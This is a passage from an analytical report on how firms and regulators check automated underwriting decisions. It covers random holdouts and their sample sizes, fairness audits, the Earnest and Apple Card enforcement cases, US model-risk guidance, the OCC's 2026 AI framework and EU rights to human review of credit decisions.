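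In Gen Re's 2025 survey, 59% of insurers used random holdouts and 14% used no check before or after issue. Those that could estimate the share of applications held out put it at 9% on average. Two thirds estimated their slippage at between 6% and 15%, and most said it was in line with their expectations. All these slippage figures are forecasts, and most of the studies come from reinsurers that sell advice on the subject. But they also bear part of the losses if the forecasts are too low, so they have some reason to get them right.

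The checks can improve underwriting. After finding undisclosed illnesses in the audits, Munich Re had underwriters reassess more than 800 files with electronic health records added at the start. The share of cases that could get an accelerated decision rose from 68% to 79%. Because of the records, some applicants who would otherwise have received an offer were declined (4%) or referred to an underwriter (8%).

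### How many cases a check needs

Suppose 5% of automated decisions are wrong, and the firm wants an estimate within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. The number of random cases it needs is:

1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 1,825

The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, 95% of which lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. The requirement rises quickly for more demanding questions.

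| Aim | Random cases needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate a 5% error rate to within 1 point | 1,825 |
| Estimate a 5% error rate to within half a point | About 7,300 |
| Estimate a 2% rate of missed declines to within half a point | About 3,000 |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 6% between two years | About 8,200 in each year |

Munich Re's *Random holdouts*, a paper on the Canadian market, recommends several hundred to 1,000 holdouts a year for a credible estimate of slippage, which seems optimistic. If 2% of 1,000 applicants should have been declined, the insurer expects to find 20 but could easily find between 12 and 29 by chance. With Klein and Li's weights, each such case adds half a percentage point to the slippage estimate, so the estimate could be between 13% and 22% when the true figure is 17%. A sample of 1,000 is large enough to estimate the overall rate of agreement,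 but that rate matters less.

Small insurers can't easily collect even that many cases. Those in Gen Re's survey received an average of 19,547 applications in 2024, and about 57% qualified for the accelerated route. Holding out 9% of these would produce about 1,000 cases a year, or 900 after withdrawals, so collecting 1,825 would take two years. If only 12% of applications were eligible for a fully automated decision, a 9% holdout would produce about 210 cases a year, and collecting 1,825 would take nearly nine years.

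High-volume lenders have a much easier task. A lender making 400 loans a day could pick 5% of them at random and have someone verify the applicant's income and debts before paying out. At 20 checks a day, it would have 1,825 verified cases in about three months. It would then know how often the recorded figures behind its debt-to-income limit are wrong, which neither the stability index nor a back-test can measure directly.

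### How far the samples replace overrides

Random checks are better than overrides at measuring how often the system is wrong. The firm picks the cases at random, so they represent everyone eligible for selection, and an underwriter examines each one without waiting years for the outcome. The underwriter's notes also explain any errors, much as a written reason for an override would.

Holdouts are much worse at protecting the firm or its customers from individual mistakes. If an insurer accepts 10,000 people without tests and should have declined 200 of them, a 5% holdout will find about ten, and the other 190 will get policies. An override at least corrects the case under review, if the underwriter is right. The possibility of a blood test may persuade some applicants to answer more honestly, but Munich Re considers holdouts a way to measure risk rather than a protection against it. Its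 paper adds that some insurers run holdouts with no procedure for using the results to change their rules.

A holdout also compares the model's forecast with another forecast, the one from full underwriting. If full underwriting is too harsh on people with well-controlled diabetes, the insurer will count the model as wrong every time it correctly accepts one of them. By contrast, a lender that makes a low-side override eventually learns whether the borrower repays the loan.

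The largest gap in these checks is wrongful refusals. Munich Re advises insurers to choose holdouts only from cases the automated system would accept, which gives the cleanest measure of slippage. That does little harm if everyone else goes to an underwriter. But some accelerated programmes automatically decline anyone who doesn't qualify, so a person the system wrongly refuses can never enter the sample. An insurer could fix this by also holding out some of the refusals. This would be cheaper than a lender's random approvals, because the insurer can find out what full underwriting would have decided without selling a policy.

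Firms may also stop checking just when they most need to. One insurer in Klein and Li's survey turned off its holdouts because of the pandemic and restarted them in spring 2022. The pause was understandable because medical examinations were hard to arrange, but the insurer lost its best measure of the model's performance during a period when its applicants may have changed a good deal.

Finally, holdouts need human underwriters to assess each sampled file in full, and to do it well enough to serve as the standard for the model. An insurer that automates every decision would have to keep some underwriters for its check samples or hire them from outside, and those who see only a few hundred files a year may gradually lose the skill the comparison depends on.

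## Audits and enforcement cases

An insurer that runs its own check samples is still reviewing its own work. Auditors, who did not build or run the system, can find faults that the firm's monitoring tends to miss, such as a rule that works as intended but should never have existed. Enforcement cases describe some of these faults in unusual detail because investigators can demand documents that firms would otherwise keep private.

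### What auditors do

Auditors often start by rerunning old applications. Suppose they take 1,000 of last year's decisions, feed the stored inputs into the model version in use on each date, and get the same result in 988 cases. The firm then has to explain the other 12. Perhaps it updated the model without recording the change, or an employee altered a decision by hand.

To rerun a past decision, auditors need the credit report as it stood on the day of the decision, because today's report could produce a different score. Even an identical result shows only that the system is consistent. If software misread a payslip the first time, the rerun will use the same wrong income, so auditors also have to compare some of the stored figures with the original documents.

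Auditors also check the hard limits. Suppose a system must refuse applicants whose debt-to-income ratio (DTI) is above 43%, and an audit finds no approved loans above that limit. This is evidence that the limit works only if some applicants above 43% had scores good enough for approval. Otherwise, the system may have refused them all because of their scores. Auditors can test the limit directly by submitting invented applications with excellent scores and DTIs of 42.9% and 43.1% to a test copy of the system. They should also look for applicants whom the system refused for exceeding the limit even though their recorded DTI was below it.

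Auditors can also change one input and leave the rest alone. If a refused applicant's score rises by 30 points when only their college changes, the lender has to justify using the college. But this test can easily miss discrimination by race. A model with no data on race gives the same score whatever race the auditor assumes, even if college or postcode largely stands in for race. Some changes also create applicants who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with 20 years in the same job.

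### A gap in approval rates

Auditors compare results between groups. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 450 of 1,000 from group B. The ratio of the approval rates is 45% ÷ 60%, or 0.75. Under a rule of thumb from American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this wide among 2,000 people. If each group had only 20 applicants, and the lender approved 12 from one and 9 from the other, the ratio would also be 0.75, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about four times in ten.

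The ratio does not show that the lender treated similar people differently, because the same totals can arise even when applicants with the same credit score have the same chance of approval in both groups.

| Credit score | Group A approved | Group B approved | Approval rate in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 560 of 800 | 350 of 500 | 70% |
| Lower | 40 of 200 | 100 of 500 | 20% |
| All applicants | 600 of 1,000 | 450 of 1,000 | 60% and 45% |

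The table does not rule out discrimination by the lender either. If credit scores understate how reliably people in group B repay, adjusting for the score hides the problem. An auditor can make almost any gap disappear by adjusting for enough characteristics that stand in for group membership, so the audit's result depends heavily on which adjustments the auditor accepts.

An approval-rate ratio at or near 1 can also mislead. If one group has better credit scores, equal approval rates might mean that the lender holds that group to a higher standard. A lender that approves 99% of one group and 97% of another has a ratio of 0.98 but refuses the second group three times as often.

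Auditors who find a gap can then search for a rule that predicts default about as well but with less disparity. Suppose that removing the college variable would leave the predicted default rate unchanged, and the model would approve 590 people from group A and 500 from group B, a ratio of 0.85. The lender would struggle to defend keeping the variable. Such alternatives can exist because models with nearly the same overall accuracy can treat particular groups quite differently.

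The selective labels problem also affects this search. The alternative model approves at least 50 people from group B whom the old model refused, and the lender has no repayment records for them. The lender is therefore partly guessing that the alternative is as accurate as the old model, unless it has been approving a few refused applicants at random.

Auditors can check the reasons that refused applicants receive. If a notice cites recent credit enquiries, the auditor can set the enquiries to zero and rescore the application. If the score rises by only 2 points, but would rise by 30 had the applicant attended a different college, the notice has misled the applicant.

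### Earnest: staff discretion, a school variable and an automatic refusal

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which is the settlement document, sets out the allegations. Earnest denies them, and the settlement avoided a trial that might have tested them.

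Earnest put applications through a prescreen, a quick score and a full risk score. The first two stages included hard limits, which the settlement calls "knockout rules". The models' scores produced a recommended decision and interest rate.

One of Earnest's knockout rules refused every applicant who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. The rule applied at the prescreen, before the full application, so Earnest turned these people away without considering whether they could repay. An annual audit that checked only whether the limits were triggered would have passed this rule each time.

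The model for refinancing student loans also used the "cohort default rate", the average loan default rate for a particular college. Two applicants with the same income and debts could get different scores because other people from their colleges had defaulted at different rates. According to the Attorney General, Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to be denied or to get worse loan terms.

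Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception to the model's recommendation. In practice, underwriters overrode the recommendations themselves, on both approval and price. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no guidance on how to balance them. An applicant with a job at a top law firm could get a better rate than the one based on their score. In internal messages, staff worried that colleagues were misapplying adjustments and discussed individual underwriters' biases.

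Earnest did not routinely record why underwriters made these exceptions, so it lost most of what it could have learned from the overrides while still taking on their risks.

Earnest employees who refused an application by hand chose the reasons for the refusal notice from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu omitted educational variables that had lowered applicants' scores, and if the real reason was missing, employees chose another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the underwriting model had refused the application, without being able to see how it had reached that decision.

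| Alleged fault | What failed | How long it lasted | Would an override have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal for lack of a green card | Hard limit | Until June 2023; no start date given | No, unless staff reviewed prescreen refusals |
| College default rate in the score | Model input | Less than three years, to September 2017 | Perhaps in single cases, but not the pattern |
| Unrecorded exceptions | Staff discretion | At most about four years, until 2018 | No, the overrides were the fault |
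| Wrong or vague refusal reasons | Menu and reason-generating model | No dates given | No, it would change the decision but not repair the notices |

The Attorney General's investigation uncovered all four. The college variable is the most informative about overrides, because underwriters could override the model the whole time it was in use and the alleged disparity still arose. An underwriter sees one file at a time, and points lost because of the applicant's college look much like points lost for any other reason. Comparing approval rates between groups could have revealed the pattern, but Earnest allegedly never tested its models for such effects. Its policy required that its compliance officer receive written certification for each new underwriting criterion, but the officer never received any.

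Underwriters' discretion may also have continued to affect lending decisions after they were no longer free to use it. Earnest launched new student loans in 2019 and allegedly designed its model for them at least partly to reproduce the earlier refinancing decisions. If underwriters had favoured people from certain careers, a model that copied their decisions would consistently favour those people too.

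Under the settlement, Earnest must test its models and knockout rules for unfair effects every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must list every knockout rule with its thresholds and dates, and put a named person in charge of the rules. For each application, it must keep the records an auditor needs for a rerun: the inputs, the prediction, how it used the prediction, the result, and the repayment record of any loan.

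Another lender might not face the same case under federal law. In July 2026, the CFPB's credit discrimination rules stopped recognising claims based only on unequal effects, although state laws did not change, according to Cobalt Intelligence's *Massachusetts Took $2.5M Over AI Underwriting*.

### The Apple Card complaints

Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card with Apple in August 2019 and made the credit decisions, often within minutes. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. PaymentsJournal's *Holy Algorithm Apple Card Shines with NY Banking Examiner* also quotes Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who reported a tenfold difference and added, "Hard to get to a human for a correction though".

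For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services ran a regression on nearly 400,000 New York applications from between the card's launch and the first complaints. The report found similar results for women and men with equivalent credit characteristics, and no violation of fair lending law. The bank also identified a lawful reason for its decision on each person who had complained to the department. Often one spouse had a mortgage or several cards in their own name and the other had much less credit history.

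This is better evidence than a few tweets, but the department didn't publish the variables in its regression or the size of any remaining gap, so outsiders can't judge whether it adjusted for a proxy for sex. The finding also concerns men and women with similar credit records, and the department says in its report that credit scores can perpetuate past discrimination even when a lender follows the law.

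According to the department, the failures were in customer service and explanation. Customers had to wait six months before they could appeal their credit terms, and the law required the bank to explain refusals but not low limits. The problem had lasted about 11 weeks when the complaints went viral. Within days, the bank reviewed the two women's files again, raised their limits to match their husbands', and dropped the six-month wait.

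The bank's increases were in effect late overrides, though of credit limits rather than refusals. They don't prove that the model was wrong, because the bank may have been responding to the publicity, and nobody has reported how the larger limits worked out. But letting ordinary customers request a prompt review might have prevented most of the confusion.

Later enforcement action over the card concerned problems that an audit limited to the credit model would not have found. In October 2024 the CFPB ordered Goldman Sachs to pay $19.8 million in redress and a $45 million penalty, mainly for mishandling disputed transactions and misleading customers about interest-free instalments. According to the CFPB's *Goldman Sachs Bank USA*, the bank's board heard four days before the launch that the disputes system was "not fully ready". Apple paid a separate $25 million penalty, and the CFPB ended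 its order against Apple in September 2025.

Goldman Sachs (2026) announced in January that it would hand the card over to Chase. In mid-November, Chase was still preparing for the change, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Plans Card Succession as Allison Beer Prepares to Leave*.

### Which failures become cases

These cases are a selected sample, so nobody can estimate from them how often automated underwriting goes wrong. The Apple Card complaints began because married couples could compare their credit limits. A single person who is refused has nobody to compare with, and someone who gets a loan they can't afford is unlikely to complain of discrimination. Investigators also choose which firms to pursue, and may favour those whose documents would make a strong case.

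The CFPB will stop publishing the written accounts in its consumer complaint database, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*. Outsiders will then have less information about those complaints.

Some evidence suggests that enforcement changes what lenders do. *Enforcing Fair Lending* (Maury, Suher and Zhang, 2026) covers fair lending actions against mortgage lenders from 1991 to 2023. After settling cases over discrimination against Black borrowers, lenders refused fewer Black applicants, which offset their earlier disparities relative to competitors. Other banks in the same cities seem to have changed their decisions too. But most of those years came before lending without any human review was common, and a fall in refusals doesn't show which kind of audit would have found the problem sooner.

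### What New York and Colorado ask of insurers

Both states are concerned with outside data, such as credit scores and purchasing habits, that insurers use to supplement or replace traditional medical and personal information. In July 2024 the New York department issued a circular letter on using such data and AI in underwriting and pricing. It sets out a three-step assessment that insurers must document, according to Alston & Bird (2024). The insurer first tests whether its system has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it does, the insurer looks for a legitimate explanation. If there is one, the insurer must still search for a less discriminatory method that would meet its business needs.

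An insurer with approval rates of 60% and 45% for two groups would have to show that the gap came from credit scores and also look for another way to predict deaths. Hinshaw's *NYSDFS Issues Final Circular for Insurers on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the letter is guidance signaling the department's enforcement priorities.

The Colorado Division of Insurance's 2023 *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* would have required life insurers to estimate each applicant's race from their name and address, then use a regression to compare approval rates across racial groups. Insurers could adjust for age, gender, tobacco use, and the type and size of the policy. If a group's approval rate differed from that of white applicants by at least 5 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level, the insurer would have to test its variables one by one.

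A 15-point gap is three times the 5-point trigger, so the insurer in the example would have to run further tests unless the permitted adjustments explained most of the gap. A trigger in percentage points can give a different result from a ratio. Approval rates of 12% and 8% have a ratio of 0.67, but the gap is only 4 points, so the draft would not require further tests. It would require them for rates of 95% and 89%, which have a ratio of 0.94 but a gap of 6 points.

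Errors in estimating race also shrink the measured gap in approval rates. Suppose the true rates are 60% for group A and 45% for group B, and that 90% of the people the method labels A and 80% of those it labels B are labeled correctly. If the mistakes are otherwise random, the observed rates will be 58.5% and 48%, and the true gap of 15 points will appear to be 10.5.

For the variable test, the insurer would fit one model of its approvals using every underwriting factor, then a second that added applicants' estimated race. If adding race lowered a credit score's weight from 0.50 to 0.40, part of the score's apparent influence probably came from its association with race. The draft would treat "any difference" in an outside variable's weight between the two models as unfair discrimination that the insurer must remedy.

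That standard is much too strict. In a regression of this type, weights usually move slightly when a relevant variable is added, even if that variable is unrelated to the others. Under the standard, a weight that moved from 0.500 to 0.499 would count as discrimination. The standard needed a minimum change or an allowance for chance.

Colorado never adopted the draft, so there are no results from an official state test to assess. In June 2026 the state reissued a bulletin excusing life, car and health insurers from describing such tests in their annual reports until it sets the standards, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. The rest of the state's governance rules still apply. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires these insurers to have a system for remedying any unfair discrimination that the state's quantitative tests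 detect, although the state has not specified those tests.

The amended rules require health insurers to keep a human in the loop when deciding on coverage, including whether to authorise a treatment in advance, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025). These decisions concern what an existing policy covers, not whether to accept an applicant.

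### Who should do the audit

Colorado's draft and New York's letter both leave the testing to the insurer. Internal staff know where the data are and can test a model before it rejects any applicants. But they work for the managers whose product they are checking, and may have little influence. BCLP's *The Future of Insurance* (2023) reports a Colorado official's complaint that some insurers had "fairly little to no governance" of these tools. Internal staff may also have a reason not to search hard for a fairer model, since finding one creates a record that the firm could have used it earlier.

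A paid outside auditor has fewer ties to the people who built the system and may have seen the same mistake at other firms, but the client usually chooses the auditor and writes the contract. A contract that covered Earnest's scores but not its knockout rules would have missed the immigration rule. National Mortgage Professional's *Marketing AI Is Where The Fair-Housing Bodies Are Buried* (2026), an opinion piece by a lawyer, makes a similar complaint that mortgage audits concentrate on underwriting and leave out the advertising systems that determine who hears about a loan.

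Regulators can demand raw data and choose which questions to investigate, as New York's Department of Financial Services did when it investigated the Apple Card. But its report came out 16 months after the first complaints. The department supervises about 1,500 financial institutions and nearly 1,800 insurers, so examining each one's models every three years would mean about 1,100 audits a year. A regulator can't do that many audits and also search every model for a fairer alternative.

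The Earnest settlement combines the three approaches. An internal team runs the annual tests. Earnest may hire an independent reviewer for its first compliance review, and if it does, it must tell the Attorney General who the reviewer is and what the contract covers. The Attorney General gets written reports and can ask for the raw data on Massachusetts customers.

This seems a sensible division of work, because frequent tests need people inside the firm, and the right to raw data lets someone outside repeat them. The arrangement would be stronger if the outside reviewer were required and the Attorney General set the scope. The routine reports stop after the first review and three annual updates. Earnest must keep testing after that, but nobody outside the company will regularly see the results.

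## What rules require and what firms report doing

Earnest has to test its models every year because it signed a settlement. Banks without such a settlement have much more freedom. On April 17, 2026, the three federal bank supervisors (the OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve) replaced the 2011 guidance on how banks should manage their models. They expect the new version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they wrote that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism".

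A footnote still lets supervisors act against a bank that breaks the law or whose poor management of its models amounts to an unsafe practice. An examiner can't fault a bank just for skipping a test, but could act if a neglected model was endangering the bank.

### Overrides drop out of the guidance

OCC (2011) told banks to examine the reasons for overrides and track how those decisions turned out. It said a model probably needed rebuilding if staff overrode it often or their overrides consistently improved on it. The 2026 guidance does not mention overrides. The OCC withdrew its 1997 credit-scoring guidance the day the 2026 guidance came out.

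The supervisors still encourage banks to listen to the people who use a model. For example, managers may question its assumptions when the results surprise them, and their feedback can improve the next version. But managers at a fully automated lender mostly see totals, and only the applicants see individual decisions.

The change has a limited effect on a lender that allows no overrides, because the old advice was to study overrides that staff had made. Before the change, an examiner could cite the 2011 guidance when asking how such a lender found its model's mistakes without overrides. An examiner can still ask, but has less guidance to cite.

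### Hard limits outside the definition of a model

The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and any fixed rules with no such theory behind their design or use. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell thinks the supervisors narrowed the definition so that the guidance would cover fewer systems.

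A 43% limit on the debt-to-income ratio (DTI) probably falls outside the definition of a model, because comparing a ratio with a fixed number isn't complex. But if analysts chose 43% after modelling how often borrowers default at each DTI, the limit's design is based on statistical theory, and their analysis may count as a model even if the limit doesn't.

Banks still have to control rules that fall outside the definition of a model, and supervisors expect each bank's own risk management to determine how. In 2011 the Federal Reserve was firmer about one group of these, writing that qualitative approaches should also face "a rigorous control process".

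A bank could easily validate its model but forget to check the rules applied alongside it. Suppose an employee updating the debt-to-income limit types 34% instead of 43%. The system then refuses every applicant whose ratio is between the two, but the bank's default figures look normal because refused applicants have no repayment records. Validating the scorecard wouldn't reveal the mistake either, since the scorecard still works. To find it, the bank would have to test the limit itself or count refusals by reason.

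### Re-testing without a calendar

Under the 2011 guidance, banks were expected to review every model at least once a year. In the 2026 version, the frequency depends on the model's purpose and method, how often it changes, the available data and "other practical constraints". A bank generally validates a model before using it, but can use it before validation if the business need is urgent. In that case, the bank should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

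Suppose a fault appears in a lender's model a month after a review, and routine monitoring misses it. At 400 loans a day, the lender would make about 134,000 loans before the next annual review, or about 426,000 if it reviewed its models every three years. However, the old annual review could simply confirm earlier work instead of fully re-testing the model, so it might have missed the fault too.

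Flexibility is reasonable because a small lender may make too few loans for a yearly test to show much. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that its guidance didn't require annual validation. According to the American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, the American Bankers Association welcomed the 2026 version as creating room for responsible innovation. According to the same piece, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded that the 2011 guidance was legally a rule. Banks therefore had some reason to treat the suggestions in that guidance as binding.

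Flexibility works best when a bank's mistakes lose it money. A bank whose model is too lenient loses money, so it has a reason to test more often, but one whose model is too strict might go years without looking for the fault.

### The OCC's framework for generative AI and agents

The April guidance covers ordinary statistical models and most machine learning used for credit scores. The supervisors excluded generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI because both are new and changing quickly. The Consumer Bankers Association, a lenders' trade group, argues in *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* that many model risk management principles are a good starting point for these systems too. The American Banker piece supports removing rules that don't fit language models but objects to putting nothing in their place.

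On November 4, 2026, the OCC partly filled the gap by publishing a framework for its examiners, OCC (2026), which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title follows a recent executive order that uses "super intelligence" for what US law had called artificial intelligence, so the framework covers systems that most people would call AI. The OCC prepared the framework with AI's help, and a person edited and approved it. It sets no expectations for banks, and they don't have to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

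Different parts of the same lending system can come under different documents.

| Part of the system | April 2026 guidance | November 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard or ordinary machine-learning model | Covered | Less relevant |
| DTI limit in fixed code | Probably outside the definition of a model | May count as a control on an agent |
| Language model that reads payslips | Excluded | Covered |
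| Agent that sends the loan offer | Excluded | Covered |

A misread payslip can pass through all four parts, so an examiner who reviews each part separately may miss how the error spreads.

The OCC suggests that banks classify each use of AI by its possible consequences, how much authority the system has to act, and how closely people oversee it. These factors matter more than the system's technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. By the same reasoning, a bank should worry more about a 20-year-old scorecard that refuses applicants on its own than about a new language model that drafts letters for an underwriter to check.

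Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the framework's two kinds of oversight. A human in the loop reviews and approves the output before the bank uses it, while a human on the loop actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene.

A lending decision is still fully automated if a person only monitors the system (is "on the loop"), unless that person can stop the decision before it takes effect. Someone monitoring 1,000 applications over an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. They might notice that approvals have doubled since the morning and suspend the system, but they are unlikely to notice that one applicant's income is overstated by $500. Monitoring is therefore a much better substitute for an underwriter's check on the whole system than for the check on individual applications.

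The OCC also lists factors that could determine how much human involvement a use of AI needs, including its consequences, its volume, and how easily the bank can reverse the AI's actions. High volume can be a reason for either less human involvement or more. A lender with a million applications a year can't afford to have a person approve each one, but a mistake in its system also harms many more people.

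### Better Markets' criticism

Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argues that the OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect borrowers. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group's main complaints are that the OCC ignored the risk that AI will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, left out the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks, and was inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

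The complaint about inconsistency seems fair. The OCC tells examiners that banks don't have to define a separate appetite for AI risk, but according to Morrison Foerster's summary, the board and senior managers may also set one. The other two complaints are somewhat overstated. The summary lists steps that boards and managers may take, such as naming the executives accountable for AI, and acknowledges that AI can make an outcome harder to explain. But these are steps a bank "may" take, so Better Markets is right that the framework leaves the choice to the bank.

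In a report published a week earlier, Better Markets called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, which would help applicants dispute wrong data. It also called for independent audits of lending models, which could reveal unfair patterns that no single applicant can see.

Examiners may be stricter than the documents suggest. Sexton (2026), in *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting*, relays a Reuters report that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask in routine examinations how banks use AI in lending, what human oversight they have, and whether they can shut a system down. Reuters relied on three unnamed sources, who said AI now comes up in every bank examination. Banks that can't answer these questions may well add oversight that no rule requires.

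### Refusal notices, discrimination and state laws in the United States

Federal law requires a lender that refuses a consumer's application to give specific reasons, or to tell the applicant how to get them. Telling applicants that they didn't score high enough isn't specific enough. Peter Idziak, a lawyer who advises mortgage companies, told Sexton's publication that a lender can't just answer, "The AI said so." In comments for Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, the National Consumer Law Center argued that AI doesn't change the need for strong consumer protection (NCLC, 2026).

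A refusal notice can expose a mistake, even though it doesn't give the applicant a right to have a person reconsider. If the notice cites "high use of available credit" and the applicant uses only 18% of their card's limit, they may realise that the lender has the wrong limit. But if the notice cites "insufficient income" without giving the income figure, the applicant can't tell from it that software misread their payslip.

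Federal supervisors now do less to detect models that apply the same rule to everyone but refuse one group more often. The OCC has stopped examining banks for these unequal effects, according to FindKnowDo's *OCC Drops "Disparate Impact" Oversight*, and the CFPB's rules no longer recognise claims based on them. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows such claims, and some state laws do too. Deliberate discrimination remains illegal nationwide. But the alleged harm from Earnest's college variable could be seen only by comparing groups, and national banks now have one less reason to make that comparison.

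States have tried to add their own protections. In May 2024, Colorado passed a broad AI law that covered lending decisions. It required risk management, impact assessments and notices, and let people appeal an adverse decision, with human review where technically feasible. Banks were exempt from several of its provisions. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but the state postponed it.

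From January 2027, California's privacy rules generally require businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions to let people opt out, unless the businesses offer an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The underlying privacy law exempts personal data that federal financial privacy law covers, which probably includes most of what a bank collects for a loan application.

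### Rights to a person in Europe

European law gives refused applicants a stronger claim to a human decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as an automatic refusal of credit. A firm can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

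In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about SCHUFA, a large German credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bureau and a lender therefore can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by splitting the score and the refusal between them. The ruling also makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by relying on an employee who nearly always follows the score.

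In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 so that a firm could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Parliament was still working on the data-protection proposals when it agreed changes to the AI Act in May 2026, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive goes further for consumer loans of up to €100,000. Member states were due to apply it from November 20, 2026. If an assessment involves automated processing, even if a person also took part, the applicant can ask for a clear explanation, give their point of view, and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. If the lender refuses an application after automated processing, it has to tell the applicant about this right. Mortgages come under a different directive.

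### The AI Act's later deadline

The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as individual decisions. Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation, explains that the Act classes AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except for systems that detect financial fraud. The Act also classes AI as high-risk if it assesses risk or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not in car or home insurance.

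The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it and can disregard, override or reverse its output. The lender or insurer that uses the system must assign this oversight to people with the right training and authority. It must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and monitor the system while it is in use. A refused applicant can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision.

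These duties probably don't require a person to look at every application. A lender could argue that it complies if trained staff can reverse any decision, even if they reverse only one in 10,000. Staff would still have the power to override, but so few reversals would provide very little of the information that overrides once did.

The Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments to the Act took effect on July 27, 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that they moved the start of these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. A system already on the market by then will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards.

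This exemption can discourage lenders from fixing outdated models. Suppose a lender introduces a scoring system in November 2027, and two years later its applicants have changed so much that the model needs rebuilding. If rebuilding counts as a substantial modification, the lender takes on all the Act's duties only if it fixes the model. It would therefore have a reason to leave the model alone even if re-testing revealed the drift.

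The Act's six-month minimum for keeping the system's logs is also short for lending, where results take 18 to 24 months to appear. A lender that deleted its logs after six months couldn't later compare its predictions with what borrowers did, though other financial rules may require it to keep them longer.

### What a lender can learn from appeals

A right to human review recovers some of the information that overrides provided. In the running example of 10,000 applicants, a fully automated lender refuses the 4,000 who score below the cut-off. If 5% of them ask for a review and reviewers approve 30% of those requests, the lender makes 60 loans that the model had refused. That is half the 120 low-side overrides that staff made in the original example.

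Some of this information may be better than what underwriters used to provide. Applicants know things that aren't in the file, such as a documented illness or a card limit that the bureau never received, and they have a strong reason to report them.

People who appeal are not typical of everyone the model refuses. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 500 people who recently changed jobs and 500 recent immigrants. If 10% of the job-changers appeal but only 2% of the immigrants do, and reviewers correct every mistake they see, they will approve 50 job-changers and 10 immigrants. A lender that judged its model by successful appeals would conclude that it made five times as many mistakes about job-changers as about immigrants. If the model had wrongly refused only 100 immigrants, then at the same 2% appeal rate there would be a 13% chance that none of them appealed.

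The lender can't correct for this just by giving the immigrants' loans more weight, because the people who appeal within each group have selected themselves, much as underwriters used to select the low scorers they liked. Those who appeal may be more confident of repaying, or better at paperwork.

Appeals also reveal almost no mistaken approvals, because people who get a loan have no reason to ask for a review. Appeals can therefore replace only low-side overrides, where a person approves an applicant the model would decline. Hard limits and check samples have to replace high-side overrides, where a person declines an applicant the model would approve.

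A reviewer who feeds the same data into the same model will get the same score and learn nothing. Even a careful reviewer may often uphold the refusal. In the earlier example, a low-side override was worthwhile only if the chance of repayment was above 83%, so the lender would still refuse an applicant with an 80% chance and never learn whether they would have repaid.

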